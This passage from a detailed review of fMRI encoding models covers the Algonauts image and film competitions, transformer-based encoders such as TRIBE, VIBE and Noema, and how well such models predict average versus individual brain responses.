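| Everything except button presses and reaction times | 64.92 |
| Everything except the time in the session | 66.09 |
| Everything except the record of earlier showings | 67.02 |
| The current picture only | 58.82 |

Retraining the model from a different random starting point changes its score by about one point, so only the earlier pictures and the button presses clearly helped on their own. The winning entry averaged many versions of the model, which raised the score to 70.85 with all inputs and 61.39 with the current picture alone. A score of 61.39 would have put the team behind the second-placed entry. Its image model was about as good as those of its rivals, and it won by a wide margin because it also used information about what the volunteers had been seeing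 and doing.

The extra inputs improved predictions most outside the visual system. There, the model's predictions correlated with the recordings at 0.16 in areas for touch and movement, 0.14 in auditory areas and 0.18 towards the front of the brain. These correlations can exceed the noise ceiling, which is nearly zero in those areas, because the ceiling applies only to models that receive nothing but the picture. Some of the improvement is unsurprising, since pressing a button activates motor cortex. In early visual cortex, the earlier pictures made little difference.

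The team also proposed, on thin evidence, that the brain replays recent pictures to keep them in working memory. Brain activity seemed to contain more information about the picture shown six or seven trials earlier than about the last one or two, and the effect recurred at regular intervals. But in another version of the processed data, the strongest effect came from pictures 24 to 30 trials back, and a second dataset showed no such pattern. The team takes the negative result as a sign that faulty processing did not create the pattern, because both datasets went through the same software. However, each picture in the second dataset was followed by nine seconds of blank screen, compared with one second in the Natural Scenes Dataset, so the software had much less overlap between responses to separate. The pattern could still come from that separation step. The team acknowledges that nobody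 has tested the replay idea in a controlled experiment.

The improvement in the score doesn't depend on the replay theory. Part of the predictable response to a photograph reflects the volunteer's task and what they viewed in the previous few minutes, so a higher competition score doesn't necessarily mean that a model explains vision better. A digital twin in the strict sense would need that context as an input.

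### Newer encoders

The 2023 scores are now history. Since then, several groups have replaced the separate regression for each voxel with a transformer, the type of network behind large language models. A linear model that keeps track of position needs a separate weight for every feature at every place in the picture. It has to learn that a face on the left excites the face area, and then learn the same thing again for a face on the right. A transformer encoder avoids this by giving each voxel or region a query, a list of numbers that the model learns during training. It divides the picture into patches and compares the query with each one:

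aⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(q·kᵢ)

predicted response = w · Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ

Here q is the region's query. The network computes two lists of numbers from each patch j, kⱼ for matching against the query and vⱼ for the patch's content. The weight aⱼ is large when the patch matches the query, and the weights of all patches add up to one. If the face area's query matches face-like patches, the model picks out the face wherever it is in the picture.

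*In Silico Mapping of Visual Categorical Selectivity Across the Whole Brain* uses an encoder of this kind with the brain divided into 1,000 functional regions, and reports that it predicts responses across the cortex better than a linear mapping does. The researchers want to find regions that prefer categories nobody has thought to test, which a localizer can't do because its categories are chosen in advance. The Universal Brain Encoder, covered in Live Science's *This AI finds patterns in visual brain activity*, predicts the response of each voxel. Each voxel has its own learned list of numbers summarising what it responds to, and the rest of the model is shared, so the model can learn from several people and scanners at once.

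Chen, Jamison and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Grid-Locked Voxels*, changed the output instead. Most encoding models produce a long list of numbers, one for each voxel, and nothing in the list indicates which voxels are neighbours. Their Neural Response Function takes a picture M and a position in the brain and returns the response at that position:

Φ(M, x, y, z) = r

The coordinates refer to a standard brain template, so the same three numbers refer to roughly the same place in every brain. One part of the model turns the picture into an embedding. Another converts the coordinates into sine and cosine values, which make it easier for a network to represent changes over short distances. A small network then combines the embedding with these values. Because one function covers the whole visual cortex, training on one voxel also affects predictions for nearby voxels. This helps when data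 are scarce, since neighbouring voxels tend to respond alike.

Chen and colleagues used data from the four volunteers who completed every session of the Natural Scenes Dataset. For each volunteer, they trained the model on about 9,000 pictures and tested it on about 1,000 others. It predicted responses better than a linear model and an older model that fits a receptive field to each voxel, even when they trained it on only a small sample of the data. They also fed the predicted responses into an existing decoder that reconstructs pictures from fMRI, and compared the reconstructions with the original pictures. This tests whether the predicted responses preserve the content of the picture, which an average correlation can fail to show.

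Chen and colleagues present the model as a step towards a "functional *digital twin*" of the human visual system, partly because researchers can query it at any resolution. But a prediction for a point between two voxels is an interpolation, and it contains no detail beyond what the scanner recorded. The version that adapts to a new person also still depends on the voxel grid, because it combines several models using weights fitted separately to each of that person's voxels.

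### Changing the activity of one region

In *Noema*, Adeli (December 2026) presented a transformer that does three jobs for which researchers normally build separate models. It predicts the brain's response to a picture, uses brain activity to infer what a person saw, and completes an activity pattern from part of it. All three involve predicting what is missing from what is given, so a single network can learn them together. Adeli trained it separately on two 7-tesla datasets. Of the models compared, it scored highest at predicting responses and at completing a pattern when also given the picture. It needed fewer training steps than a set of specialised models.

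Because Noema can complete patterns, researchers can run a new kind of in-silico experiment. They use the model to predict every brain region's response to a picture, change the predicted activity of one region, and then use the model to predict how activity in the other regions would change.

Adeli checked the results using volunteers' responses to repeated showings of the same picture. These responses vary from one showing to the next, and those of some regions tend to rise and fall together. Because the picture doesn't change, these shared changes must have another source. The responses Noema generated after a perturbation reproduced these correlations more closely than those of a ridge regression that Adeli perturbed in the same way.

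This is weaker evidence than a real intervention, because two regions can vary together without either affecting the other. Suppose region A's activity is the sum of its own random fluctuations and fluctuations caused by alertness. Region B has its own random fluctuations plus the same effect of alertness, and all these fluctuations are equally large. The two regions then correlate at 0.5, and when A is one unit higher, B is half a unit higher on average. A model that has learnt this will predict that raising A by one unit raises B by half a unit, and it will match the natural correlation perfectly. But if an electrode raised A by one unit without changing alertness, B would not change.

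Shared causes like this are probably common in such recordings. Alertness varies during a session, a volunteer may recognise a picture on its third showing, and the Memory Encoding Model paper found traces of the task and recent pictures across much of the cortex. Beating ridge regression shows that Noema captures the natural correlations better than a simple method does, but not that activity in one region causes the changes in another. Adeli proposes using the model to screen hypotheses about how regions interact, which could be useful if experiments on real brains follow.

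Such experiments are slow. *Mapping how local perturbations influence systems-level brain dynamics* (2016) describes a different type of model, which simulates the effects of brain stimulation using the average wiring of 75 healthy young adults. The model covers 513 regions. The researchers considered it experimentally validated for only two, and described the effects of stimulating the others as predictions still to be tested.

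### Choosing pictures with a model

Models can help researchers choose which pictures to show. *In silico discovery of representational relationships across visual cortex* (Gifford, Jastrzębowska and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025) used them this way to study how visual areas relate to one another. Each of the eight volunteers in the Natural Scenes Dataset saw at most about 10,000 of the 73,000 pictures in its design. The researchers fitted encoding models to each person and predicted that person's responses to all 73,000. They then searched for pictures that would push two areas' responses in the same direction or in opposite directions. If many pictures strongly activate one area and quiet the other, the two areas must respond to different things.

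For V1 and V4, an area a few stages further on, the search found four sets of pictures. Those predicted to activate V1 and suppress V4 were full of fine detail, such as dense green vegetation. Those predicted to do the opposite showed objects against a plain background, such as an aeroplane in the sky. Cluttered plates of food were predicted to activate both areas, and empty skies neither. To find out which features mattered, Gifford and colleagues also used an image generator to evolve pictures that were as simple as possible, measured by compressed file size, but kept the intended effect on the model. The pictures for V1 became a uniform fine pattern, and those for V4 became small object-like shapes on a uniform background.

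The model also suggested that the early areas respond mostly to the same things, and that areas differ more the farther apart they are in the processing hierarchy. Among later areas, those for faces and bodies resembled each other, as did two areas involved in scenes and navigation. These results held when the researchers used pictures from two other collections. The results for the early areas also held when the researchers fitted the models to a different set of scans.

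Gifford and colleagues then showed the pictures selected for V1 and V4 to six new people in a scanner. The pictures had the predicted effects, except that those meant to quiet V1 and activate V4 quieted V1 but did not reliably activate V4. The researchers also tested sets of pictures chosen to make the detailed activity patterns in the two areas more similar or less similar, and both kinds of set had the intended effect.

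This is good evidence for the models, because the pictures were chosen by searching through the models' predictions and then tested on people whose data had not been used to fit the models. But the new scans tested only one of the 28 possible pairs among the eight modelled areas. V1's preference for fine detail and V4's preference for object-like shapes were already known, so the experiment mainly confirmed that the method works. It also shows only how the two areas respond to the same pictures, not whether either influences the other.

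Other groups now use models in the same way. Vision Sciences Society's *Functional Organization of Visual Pathways 2*, a conference programme, includes a study by Henderson and colleagues that uses an image generator to optimise pictures for regions of higher visual cortex. It also presents BERG, a toolkit of encoding models for in-silico experiments, which Gifford and colleagues used for their work on visual areas. Such experiments can also distinguish between models that score similarly on ordinary tests. In October 2026, the Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* reported that leading models appeared to predict brain activity equally well. Differences emerged when researchers used the models to create pictures meant to control the firing of neurons precisely and showed those pictures to monkeys.

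### A narrow range of pictures

All the photographs in the Natural Scenes Dataset come from one collection, COCO. The test pictures therefore show the same sorts of scene as the training pictures, and a good score could partly reflect patterns specific to that collection. A companion dataset, NSD-synthetic, provides an out-of-distribution test by recording the same eight people's responses to artificial images. Gifford and colleagues' models explained 78% of the explainable variance in V1 for ordinary photographs and 61% for the artificial images. The figure fell from 73% to 52% in V2, from 65% to 47% in V3, and from 53% to 39% in V4. The models therefore kept between 70% and 80% of their score on pictures very unlike those used to fit them, which a model that had only memorised the regularities of COCO could not do. But the drop is large enough that a score on held-out COCO photographs overstates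 how well a model would predict the response to whatever a person might look at.

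## How do models predict the brain's response to a film?

A film adds movement, sound, speech and a story to what a photograph shows, so a model that predicts the brain's response to a film has to combine several kinds of information and take account of what happened earlier. The main public test of such models is the 2025 Algonauts competition, the successor to the competition that used photographs. The winning model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.21 with the responses to films unlike those used to train it, and a much simpler linear model scored almost as well.

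### Four people and almost 80 hours of film

The recordings come from the Courtois Project on Neuronal Modelling (CNeuroMod) in Montreal, which scans a handful of people for far longer than an ordinary study does. The competition used almost 80 hours of fMRI from each of four participants (Gifford, Bersch and colleagues, 2025, *The Algonauts Project 2025 Challenge*). Teams received 65 of those hours for training: 55 hours of the sitcom *Friends* (seasons one to six) and ten hours of *The Bourne Supremacy*, *Hidden Figures*, *The Wolf of Wall Street* and the BBC nature documentary *Life*. The participants watched *Hidden Figures* and *Life* twice and everything else once.

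The scanner took an image every 1.49 seconds. The organisers averaged the signals from the voxels within each of 1,000 parcels, so a model predicts 1,000 numbers per image instead of hundreds of thousands. Averaging cancels some of the noise but removes any pattern finer than a parcel.

The organisers kept the other recordings for two tests. For six months, teams could submit unlimited predictions of the responses to season seven of *Friends*, which has the same main characters and style as the training episodes. Then, for one week in July 2025, each team had ten attempts to predict the responses to two hours of clips that the organisers had kept secret. The clips came from *Pulp Fiction*, the animated film *Princess Mononoke*, the French-language series *Passe-partout*, the stick-figure animation *World of Tomorrow*, the nature documentary *Planet Earth*, and *The Pawnshop*, a silent black-and-white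 film with Charlie Chaplin. Only this second, out-of-distribution test decided the winners.

The score is the correlation over time between predicted and measured activity in a parcel, averaged over all parcels, films and people. The organisers' linear model, which used pictures, sound and language, scored 0.20 on *Friends* and 0.09 on the unfamiliar films.

### How TRIBE turns a film into a prediction

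The winner was TRIBE, which d'Ascoli and colleagues built at Meta. It predicts brain responses from the embeddings of three pretrained networks. The language model Llama 3.2 processes each word of the transcript together with the 1,024 words before it. The speech network Wav2Vec-BERT processes the soundtrack in 60-second chunks, and the video network V-JEPA 2 processes 64 frames from the preceding four seconds. The researchers averaged the video embedding over the whole frame to keep it small, which discards information about where things are on the screen. They expected this to hurt predictions in early visual areas, where position matters most.

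The three networks produce embeddings at different rates, so d'Ascoli and colleagues converted them all to two per second. For each half-second step, they added up the embeddings of all words that overlapped it and computed one video embedding. They reduced the audio embeddings from 50 per second to two. For each kind of input, they then combined embeddings from several layers of the network and compressed them to 1,024 numbers. Finally, they joined the three sets, which gave 3,072 numbers for each half-second of film.

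A transformer with eight layers then processes a stretch of 100 scans, about two and a half minutes of film. It calculates how relevant each half-second step is to every other one and combines their information accordingly, much as the transformer encoders for photographs do with patches of a picture. This lets the model learn the haemodynamic delay from the data and use information from a minute earlier. The same transformer handles all four participants, with a learned list of numbers as input to identify each person. An averaging step then reduces its output to one embedding per scan.

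Each participant has their own output layer, which predicts the response of each of the 1,000 parcels as a weighted sum of the embedding's values, as ridge regression would. This design rests on the assumption that people process a film in largely the same way and differ mainly in how each parcel's activity reflects that processing.

During training, the researchers also blanked out each kind of input at random, usually with a probability of 0.2, but always left at least one intact. This technique, called modality dropout, keeps the model from relying too heavily on one kind of input and prepares it for films that lack one, such as speech.

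The competition entry combines 1,000 of these models. They start from different random numbers and differ in details such as the dropout rate and the measure of error used in training. For each parcel, d'Ascoli and colleagues weighted the models by how well they did there on validation data:

weight of model m in parcel p = exp(sₘₚ / 0.3) / Σₖ exp(sₖₚ / 0.3)

Here sₘₚ is the correlation that model m achieved in parcel p, and the sum runs over all 1,000 models. A model that predicts auditory cortex well and visual cortex poorly gets more weight in auditory cortex than in visual cortex. But a model that scores 0.33 in a parcel gets only e^0.1, or about 1.1, times the weight of one that scores 0.30. Unless the researchers rescaled the scores first, their method is close to a plain average.

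### What each part contributes

To find out what the parts are worth, d'Ascoli and colleagues retrained TRIBE with some of them missing:

| Version of TRIBE | Mean correlation |
|---|---|
| Text only | 0.22 |
| Audio only | 0.24 |
| Video only | 0.25 |
| Text and video | 0.30 |
| Text, audio and video | 0.31 |
| All inputs, separate model for each person | 0.29 |
| All inputs, no transformer | 0.23 |

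Adding a second kind of input improves predictions much more than adding a third. Adding audio to text and video raises the correlation by only about 0.01, probably because the transcript already contains much of the useful information in the soundtrack.

Removing the transformer reduces TRIBE's prediction accuracy the most, but this doesn't show that the model needs a transformer in particular. The transformer is also the part that carries information from one time step to another, so without it the model has little means of allowing for the BOLD delay. The linear model that Torrico Villanueva and colleagues built lost even more accuracy when they removed the time filter described earlier. Both models need some way of combining information over time.

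Training on four people at once raises TRIBE's score by about 0.02 and the linear model's by 0.01. Torrico Villanueva and colleagues' model scored 0.302 on held-out *Friends* episodes when each person had their own output layer and 0.273 when all four shared one, so most of what the model can predict is common to all four people.

d'Ascoli and colleagues report no such comparison for modality dropout. Scotti and Tripathy (2025), in *Insights from the Algonauts 2025 Winners*, suggest that it was especially useful for the silent Chaplin film, but the scores give little support to this idea. TRIBE's correlation on that film was 0.169. The linear model, for which Torrico Villanueva and colleagues describe no modality dropout, averaged 0.175 when they gave it a dummy transcript made of time stamps. A version without the language model averaged 0.180, although the researchers had also changed its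 training films. Dropout may still have helped TRIBE, but other models managed the silent film without it.

### Small margins at the top

TRIBE finished first of 263 teams, and the next four were close behind:

| Entry | Type of model | Unfamiliar films | Behind TRIBE |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRIBE (Meta) | Transformer | 0.2146 | – |
| VIBE (team NCG) | Two transformers | 0.2096 | 0.0050 |
| SDA | Recurrent networks | 0.2094 | 0.0052 |
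| MedARC | Linear | 0.2085 | 0.0061 |
| CVIU-UARK | No report released | 0.2055 | 0.0091 |

d'Ascoli and colleagues call their lead substantial, since the gap to second place is wider than the gap between second and fifth. That is true, but it did not last long. After the competition, VIBE's developers fixed some bugs, reused techniques from the second phase and reached 0.2125. Torrico Villanueva and colleagues, who make up the MedARC team, reached 0.2117 by averaging more models. On *Friends*, VIBE had already beaten TRIBE by 0.3198 to 0.3195. TRIBE did not win for every participant either. For the one whose responses were hardest to predict, the SDA model scored 0.1798 and TRIBE 0.1720.

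It is hard to tell whether such margins are more than luck, because the competition server returns only summary scores. Bui, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *MultiFlow*, therefore could not run a significance test on the similarly small differences between their model and the leading entries.

### Two transformers, a recurrent network and a linear model

In *VIBE*, Schad, Dixit and colleagues (2025) used two transformers. One combined the text, sound and video embeddings from the same scan, and the other then combined information across scans. They also used more pretrained networks than Meta did, and gave their language model the whole transcript of a clip at once, along with an added line that usually named the film and an instruction to focus on emotion. Using the full transcript instead of a short window improved predictions mainly in the default mode network, a set of regions that seem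 to follow the story over longer periods.

Schad and colleagues measured how much their main modelling choices improved the prediction score on *Friends*. Averaging 20 models added 0.011 to 0.012, and training separate models for visual cortex and the default mode network added another 0.003 to 0.004. Letting the model use later moments of the film to predict the current response added about 0.002. They relate this last gain to the theory that the brain constantly predicts what will happen next. A simpler explanation is that neighbouring moments of a film resemble each other and later moments often clarify the current one, so later frames could help a model even if the viewer anticipated nothing. The effect is also small. In the linear model, restricting the filter to earlier moments lowered the score only from 0.304 to 0.301.

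*Multimodal Recurrent Ensembles for Predicting Brain Responses to Naturalistic Movies (Algonauts 2025)*, by Eren, Kucukahmetler and Scherf (2025), describes the SDA team's model. It uses recurrent networks, an older type of network that goes through a film one scan at a time and carries a running summary forward. Each kind of input has its own network, which runs through the film in both directions. The team averages the summaries and passes the average to another recurrent network, followed by a separate output layer for each person. Learned weights and attention worked no better than the simple average, and a transformer brought no meaningful gain.

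The MedARC model is the simplest. It compresses the embeddings from each of five pretrained networks to 192 numbers, applies the 67-second filter, adds the five results and computes a weighted sum for each parcel. Every step is linear. The model has 3.5 million adjustable numbers and trains in under two minutes on one modern graphics processor. A single copy scored 0.203 on the unfamiliar films.

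### Architecture, features or averaging?

MedARC's linear model shows that the leading entries gained little from more elaborate architectures. The organisers' baseline, also linear, scored 0.09, while TRIBE's 1,000 models reached 0.215. A single copy of the MedARC model achieves about nine tenths of that improvement, so most of it must come from better embeddings, the long time filter and joint training on several people.

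The embeddings probably matter most. The MedARC model scored 0.173 on held-out *Friends* episodes with only the speech network Whisper as input, and 0.276 with only Qwen2.5-Omni, a network that takes in pictures, sound and text together. Among changes to the rest of the model, only removing the time filter made as much difference. The pretrained networks are large and highly nonlinear, so most of the difficult computation happens before the encoding model begins.

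Bui and colleagues compared three of the competition models more directly by retraining one copy of each on the same embeddings from ten pretrained networks. On the unfamiliar films, the linear model scored 0.205, VIBE 0.197 and TRIBE 0.171. The researchers warn against treating these scores as a ranking of the original systems, because TRIBE was designed for three pretrained networks and probably worked poorly with ten. The linear model's small lead over VIBE is more informative, although VIBE was not designed for these inputs either.

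Scotti and Tripathy conclude that "Architecture didn't really matter". They belong to the MedARC team and so have an interest in that view, but the results mostly support it for the leading entries. A poorly chosen model can still do badly. When Bui and colleagues trained their own large transformer to minimise squared error, it matched their copy of TRIBE on *Friends*, but its score fell to 0.132 on the unfamiliar films. They then trained the same transformer to generate a range of plausible responses instead of a single best guess. Averaging five of these responses raised the score to 0.208. They attribute the difference to less overfitting, meaning that the model learned fewer patterns that hold only in the training films.

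Averaging the predictions of many models improves accuracy slightly but reliably. Each model makes some errors that depend only on its random starting point, and averaging partly cancels these while keeping what the models agree on. In the SDA team's tests, the average of 100 models scored 0.270, compared with 0.265 for the best type of single model. MedARC's submitted ensemble improved on a single default model by about 0.006, and VIBE gained up to 0.012. Only 0.009 separated the top five teams, so averaging could easily have decided their order.

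Scotti and Tripathy believe that TRIBE won because it weighted its models separately for each parcel. This is still a guess, because d'Ascoli and colleagues did not report how a single TRIBE model scored on the unfamiliar films. Schad and colleagues tried several ways of combining their models that were more sophisticated than a plain average, including weights based on correlation, but none did better. They also found that using more than 20 models helped very little.

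Later work has passed TRIBE's winning score. *MIRAGE* (Gokce, AlKhamissi and Schrimpf, May 2026) reported 0.217 on the unfamiliar films for a single model and 0.227 for an average of 15. Their model takes all its embeddings from one network, Qwen3-Omni, and selects which of that network's 48 layers to use at each moment. In their comparisons, processing pictures, sound and text together in that network worked better than processing them separately and combining the results.

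This is compatible with Schad and colleagues' finding that embeddings from Qwen2.5-Omni added almost nothing to VIBE, because VIBE already had embeddings from separate text, sound and video networks. On their own, embeddings from a single layer of Qwen2.5-Omni still reached a score of about 0.26 on *Friends*, so such a network can replace several specialised ones.

Researchers can already use some of these models in place of a scanner. BERG's *fmri-cneuromod_algo2025-vibe* is a lighter version of VIBE that predicts the response to any video with a transcript, but only for one of the same four people. Gokce and colleagues offer MIRAGE with the same restriction and expect it to work best on narrative video like *Friends*. Meta's second version of TRIBE is meant to extend the method to new people.

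### What a correlation of 0.21 means

In a single parcel, a correlation of 0.21 means that the predictions account for about 4% of the variation in the recording. That sounds like very little, but much of the recording is noise, and the average includes many parcels that hardly respond to films. The change between films tells more about the model:

| Film or series | TRIBE's mean correlation |
|---|---|
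| *Friends*, season seven | 0.320 |
| *Pulp Fiction* | 0.260 |
| *Princess Mononoke* | 0.245 |
| *Passe-partout* | 0.232 |
| *World of Tomorrow* | 0.192 |
| *Planet Earth* | 0.189 |
| *The Pawnshop* | 0.169 |

TRIBE loses a third of its score on average when it moves from *Friends* to unfamiliar films. The organisers' baseline loses more than half, so the better models' success does not come only from the regularities of one sitcom. Scores are highest for live action with plenty of dialogue and lowest for a silent comedy. Similarly, Torrico Villanueva and colleagues' model predicted *Life* much less well than *Hidden Figures*, and they point out that *Life* has no human characters or storyline.

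Individual scores varied widely around these averages. On *Planet Earth*, TRIBE scored 0.148 for one participant and 0.233 for another, a wider gap than the one between the averages for *Pulp Fiction* and *World of Tomorrow*. The exact order of the films is tentative because the test used one short set of clips per film and four viewers.

A lower score on an unfamiliar film could also mean that the film evokes less consistent brain responses, which lowers the noise ceiling. d'Ascoli and colleagues calculated the normalised correlation of 0.54 from *Hidden Figures* and *Life*, the two films that participants saw twice. The held-out films have no repeated recordings, so nobody can calculate how much of the drop comes from the model and how much from the recordings.

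To estimate how much their model misses, Torrico Villanueva and colleagues also predicted each participant's response to *Life* from the brain activity of the other three, who had watched the same film. These predictions were better across the whole brain than the encoding model's predictions from the film, so the recordings contain responses to the film that the model fails to predict. The gap was largest in the dorsal attention network, a group of regions that help direct attention and gaze. Part of the gap may arise because viewers often look at the same spot at the same time, and none of the encoding models receives their eye movements as input.

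### Which regions the models predict best

The models do best in areas for hearing and language. d'Ascoli and colleagues found that TRIBE came close to the noise ceiling there. In the competition, the SDA model got the highest score for any single parcel, 0.63 when averaged over the four people. That was three times the winning average for the whole cortex. SDA did particularly well at predicting responses to sound.

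That model predicted activity least accurately in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. Eren and colleagues suspected that their language embeddings did not include enough earlier context, so they added the transcripts of previous episodes. They also tried training the model on sensory regions first and giving the other regions more weight later. Both changes helped a little, but neither solved the problem.

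For *Friends*, Schad and colleagues found some of the poorest predictions in limbic areas, the temporal pole and parts of the networks that control attention. For the unfamiliar films, scores dropped most in frontal and inferior temporal regions. Schad and colleagues suggest that activity in some of these areas depends on the viewer's memories, interpretation of the scene or bodily state, none of which is in the film. If so, better embeddings would not help much. But fMRI also picks up a particularly weak signal from some of these regions, including the limbic ones, and the low scores alone don't show which explanation is right.

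### Where combining picture, sound and text helps

Combining all three kinds of input helps most in association cortex, which receives information from several senses. d'Ascoli and colleagues compared the full model with the best of the three single-input models in every parcel of one participant's brain. The full model's advantage reached about 30% in prefrontal cortex and in the area where the parietal, occipital and temporal lobes meet. In primary visual cortex, the video-only model did better than the full model. Schad and colleagues likewise found that visual cortex benefited most from a separate model.

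The researchers also gave the trained TRIBE model one kind of input at a time and mapped which kind best predicted the response in each part of the brain. Sound did best near the auditory areas of the temporal lobe, video at the back of the brain, and text in large parts of the parietal and prefrontal lobes. This agrees with what neuroscientists already knew about these regions, which is a useful check on the model.

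The overall ranking of the three inputs varies much more between studies. Text was the weakest single input in TRIBE but the strongest in tests by Bui and colleagues, where it scored 0.217, compared with 0.204 for video and 0.160 for audio. Text also contributed most to VIBE's predictions. These teams used different pretrained networks and gave their language models different amounts of context, so the ranking depends on the quality of the embeddings as well as on the brain.

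d'Ascoli and colleagues say that their model captures interactions between the senses. The improvement from combining inputs doesn't establish this. Suppose that half the neurons in a parcel respond only to voices and the other half only to faces. A model with sound and video will predict the parcel's average activity better than a model with either one, even though no neuron combines the two. Simply adding the two predictions would be enough. The MedARC model does add up its inputs, and it scored nearly as well as TRIBE, although some of its embeddings come from networks that had already combined the senses. To find a real interaction, researchers would have to show that a region's response to a face and voice together differs from the sum of its responses to each alone. That would take stimuli designed for the purpose.

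## Can a model stand in for people it was not trained on?

A model can predict a new group's average response, often more accurately than a scan of one member of the group does. Predicting how one new person will differ from that average is much harder, and a model whose only input is the stimulus needs some data from that person to do it. Much of the evidence comes from TRIBE v2, the successor to the Meta model that won the 2025 film competition.

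### Trained on 25 people, not 720

d'Ascoli and colleagues released TRIBE v2 in March 2026 and revised the paper in May. It still feeds embeddings from three pretrained networks into an eight-layer transformer, but it predicts far more than the 1,000 parcels of the first version: 20,484 vertices on the surface of the cortex and 8,802 voxels in deeper structures, where it does less well. The training data now include silent video, short clips and spoken stories as well as films. The researchers also removed slow drifts from the recordings. A model that takes in 100 seconds at a time can learn to predict such drifts, which raises its score in regions where it otherwise predicts little. Removing them lowers the scores, so they aren't directly comparable with the competition results. Finally, the new version has an output layer for people whose brains it has no data on.

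d'Ascoli and colleagues list the recordings they used:

| Dataset | Use | People | Hours of fMRI | Material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNeuroMod | Training | 4 | 268.7 | Films and television |
| BOLD Moments | Training | 10 | 61.9 | Three-second video clips |
| Lebel2023 | Training | 8 | 85.8 | Spoken stories |
| Wen2017 | Training | 3 | 35.2 | Silent video |
| **All training data** | | **25** | **451.6** | |
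| Naturalistic Neuroimaging Database | Test | 86 | 160.6 | Full-length films |
| Le Petit Prince | Test | 112 | 180.2 | A spoken story |
| Narratives | Test | 321 | 146.6 | Spoken stories |
| Human Connectome Project | Test | 176 | 178.7 | Films |
| **All test data** | | **695** | **666.1** | |

The paper's abstract mentions "over 1,000 hours of fMRI across 720 subjects". This total covers both training and testing, but many readers have taken it for the size of the training set. The Decoder's *Meta's new AI model predicts how your brain reacts to images* reports that Meta trained the model on 720 people. Brain Encoding Response Generator's *fmri-dascoli_2026-tribe_v2*, the model's page in the BERG toolkit, gives the number of people as 25 in one paragraph and 720 in another.

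The correct figure of 25 training volunteers makes the results more impressive, because a model trained on all 720 people would have had no new people left to predict. It also means that the model's estimate of an average brain comes from those 25 volunteers, four of whom supplied about 60% of the training hours.

### Predicting the average person

As in the first version, each person in the training data has a separate output layer. One time in ten during training, however, the researchers bypassed these layers and used a single shared one, which has to predict the response without knowing whose it is. Training minimises the squared error, and this determines what the shared layer learns. If N people with responses y₁ to y_N have seen the same stimulus, the best single prediction f is the one that minimises

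(y₁ − f)² + (y₂ − f)² + … + (y_N − f)²

Setting the derivative with respect to f to zero gives f = (y₁ + y₂ + … + y_N)/N, the mean. The shared layer therefore learns to predict an average response, and its prediction for a given film is the same whoever is watching. The model uses this layer by default, and BERG offers no other mode.

d'Ascoli and colleagues used this layer for zero-shot prediction in the four test studies, with no further training. They correlated the predictions with the average response of each group, then did the same with each participant's own recording. In all four studies, the model matched the group better than most participants did. The gap was widest in the Human Connectome Project, which has the cleanest recordings. There, the model's correlation with the group response was near 0.4, about twice that of the median participant.

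This result comes partly from averaging out noise. The Decoder points out that heartbeats, head movements and the scanner itself distort every recording. A single participant's recording contains all of this distortion, but averaging over many people cancels most of it, and a model's prediction has no scanner noise.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose the response at one point on the cortex has a part that everyone shares, with a variance of 1, and a part that is independent in each person, with a variance of 24. One person's recording then correlates with the shared part at 1/√25, or 0.2. Averaging 175 other people reduces the variance of the individual part to 24/175, or about 0.14, and the person's recording correlates with that average at 0.19. A noise-free model needs a correlation of only 0.43 with the shared part to correlate with the same average at 0.4. It would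 then score about twice as high as the typical participant while explaining about 18% of the variance in the shared response. A model that predicted the shared response perfectly would score 0.94.

The individual part in this example contains both noise and stable differences between people. If Anna finds a scene frightening and Ben finds it funny, their brains may respond differently every time they watch it. Averaging across people removes these differences along with the noise, so a model can get better at predicting the average person's response without getting closer to being Anna's digital twin.

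For many purposes, researchers want the average response. Most fMRI studies report group results, and d'Ascoli and colleagues suggest using the model to pilot studies before scanning anyone. But a doctor who wanted to know whether Anna's brain responds unusually would still have to scan her, and the model could at most provide the norm for comparison.

### Up to an hour of data from each person

To model individuals, d'Ascoli and colleagues fine-tuned TRIBE v2 on half of each test participant's recordings, at most one hour, and tested it on the other half. They updated all of the model's weights in a single pass through the data. Each person also needed a new output layer. A full layer would have 1,152 × 20,484 weights, or almost 24 million, so the researchers first compressed the transformer's output to 128 numbers, which reduced the layer to about 2.6 million weights.

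Fine-tuning TRIBE v2 significantly improved its predictions of individual responses in all four studies. The fine-tuned model scored two to four times as high as a linear model trained from scratch on each person. This comparison favors TRIBE v2, because the linear model learned from at most an hour of recordings, while TRIBE v2 had already learned from about 450 hours of recordings from other people.

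The improvement over the zero-shot version is more relevant, but it doesn't have to come from learning about individuals. Each test study has its own scanner, preprocessing and material, so an hour of Anna's recordings contains information about the study as well as about Anna. A model could improve by adapting to the study alone.

Researchers could separate these explanations by testing each person's model on other people's responses, as the face-area study did. If Anna's model predicts Ben's responses as well as Ben's own model does, fine-tuning has captured nothing that distinguishes them. d'Ascoli and colleagues report no such test for TRIBE v2, and later users have mostly run the model in its average-person mode, so it is not yet known whether a fine-tuned TRIBE v2 predicts the person it was tuned on better than it predicts others.

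Other encoding models provide some evidence of differences between people. *NeuroVolve* (2025) describes a method for evolving pictures that should strongly activate a chosen region in a particular person's brain. In all six regions tested, the 50 best pictures for one person resembled each other more than they resembled another person's. The models could have produced this result by fitting different noise, so the researchers also picked natural photographs using the measured responses. These showed the same tendency, though not significantly in every region. In the face area, pairs of people with similar pictures according to the model also tended to have similar pictures according to the scans (r = 0.58), so the individual differences there are probably real. The evidence for V1 fell just short of significance.

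Even real individual differences in brain responses may not carry over to perception. *Alignment of visual brain encoding models with individual perceptual similarity judgments* (2026) compared encoding models with people's judgements of how similar pictures look. The models preserved the pattern of which people had similar fMRI responses, but not the pattern of which people made similar judgements. Fine-tuning the models on the judgements of people in general brought them closer to human perception overall, but they still did not capture whose judgements were alike.

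### Adding a person's recent brain activity

A model can also become more personal without being fitted to a person, by taking that person's recent brain activity as an input. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *When Model Complexity Matters in Cross-Subject Naturalistic fMRI Prediction*, compared this approach with models that receive only the stimulus, including a version of TRIBE v2 that they trained from scratch. Their largest test used Human Connectome Project recordings, with 107 people for training and 32 for testing. The way activity in different brain regions rises and falls together varies from person to person, but the predictions of the stimulus-only models showed little or no such variation.

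The simplest model with access to recent activity is linear:

predicted response(t) = b + A₁y(t − 1) + A₂y(t − 2) + … + A₈y(t − 8) + Bx(t)

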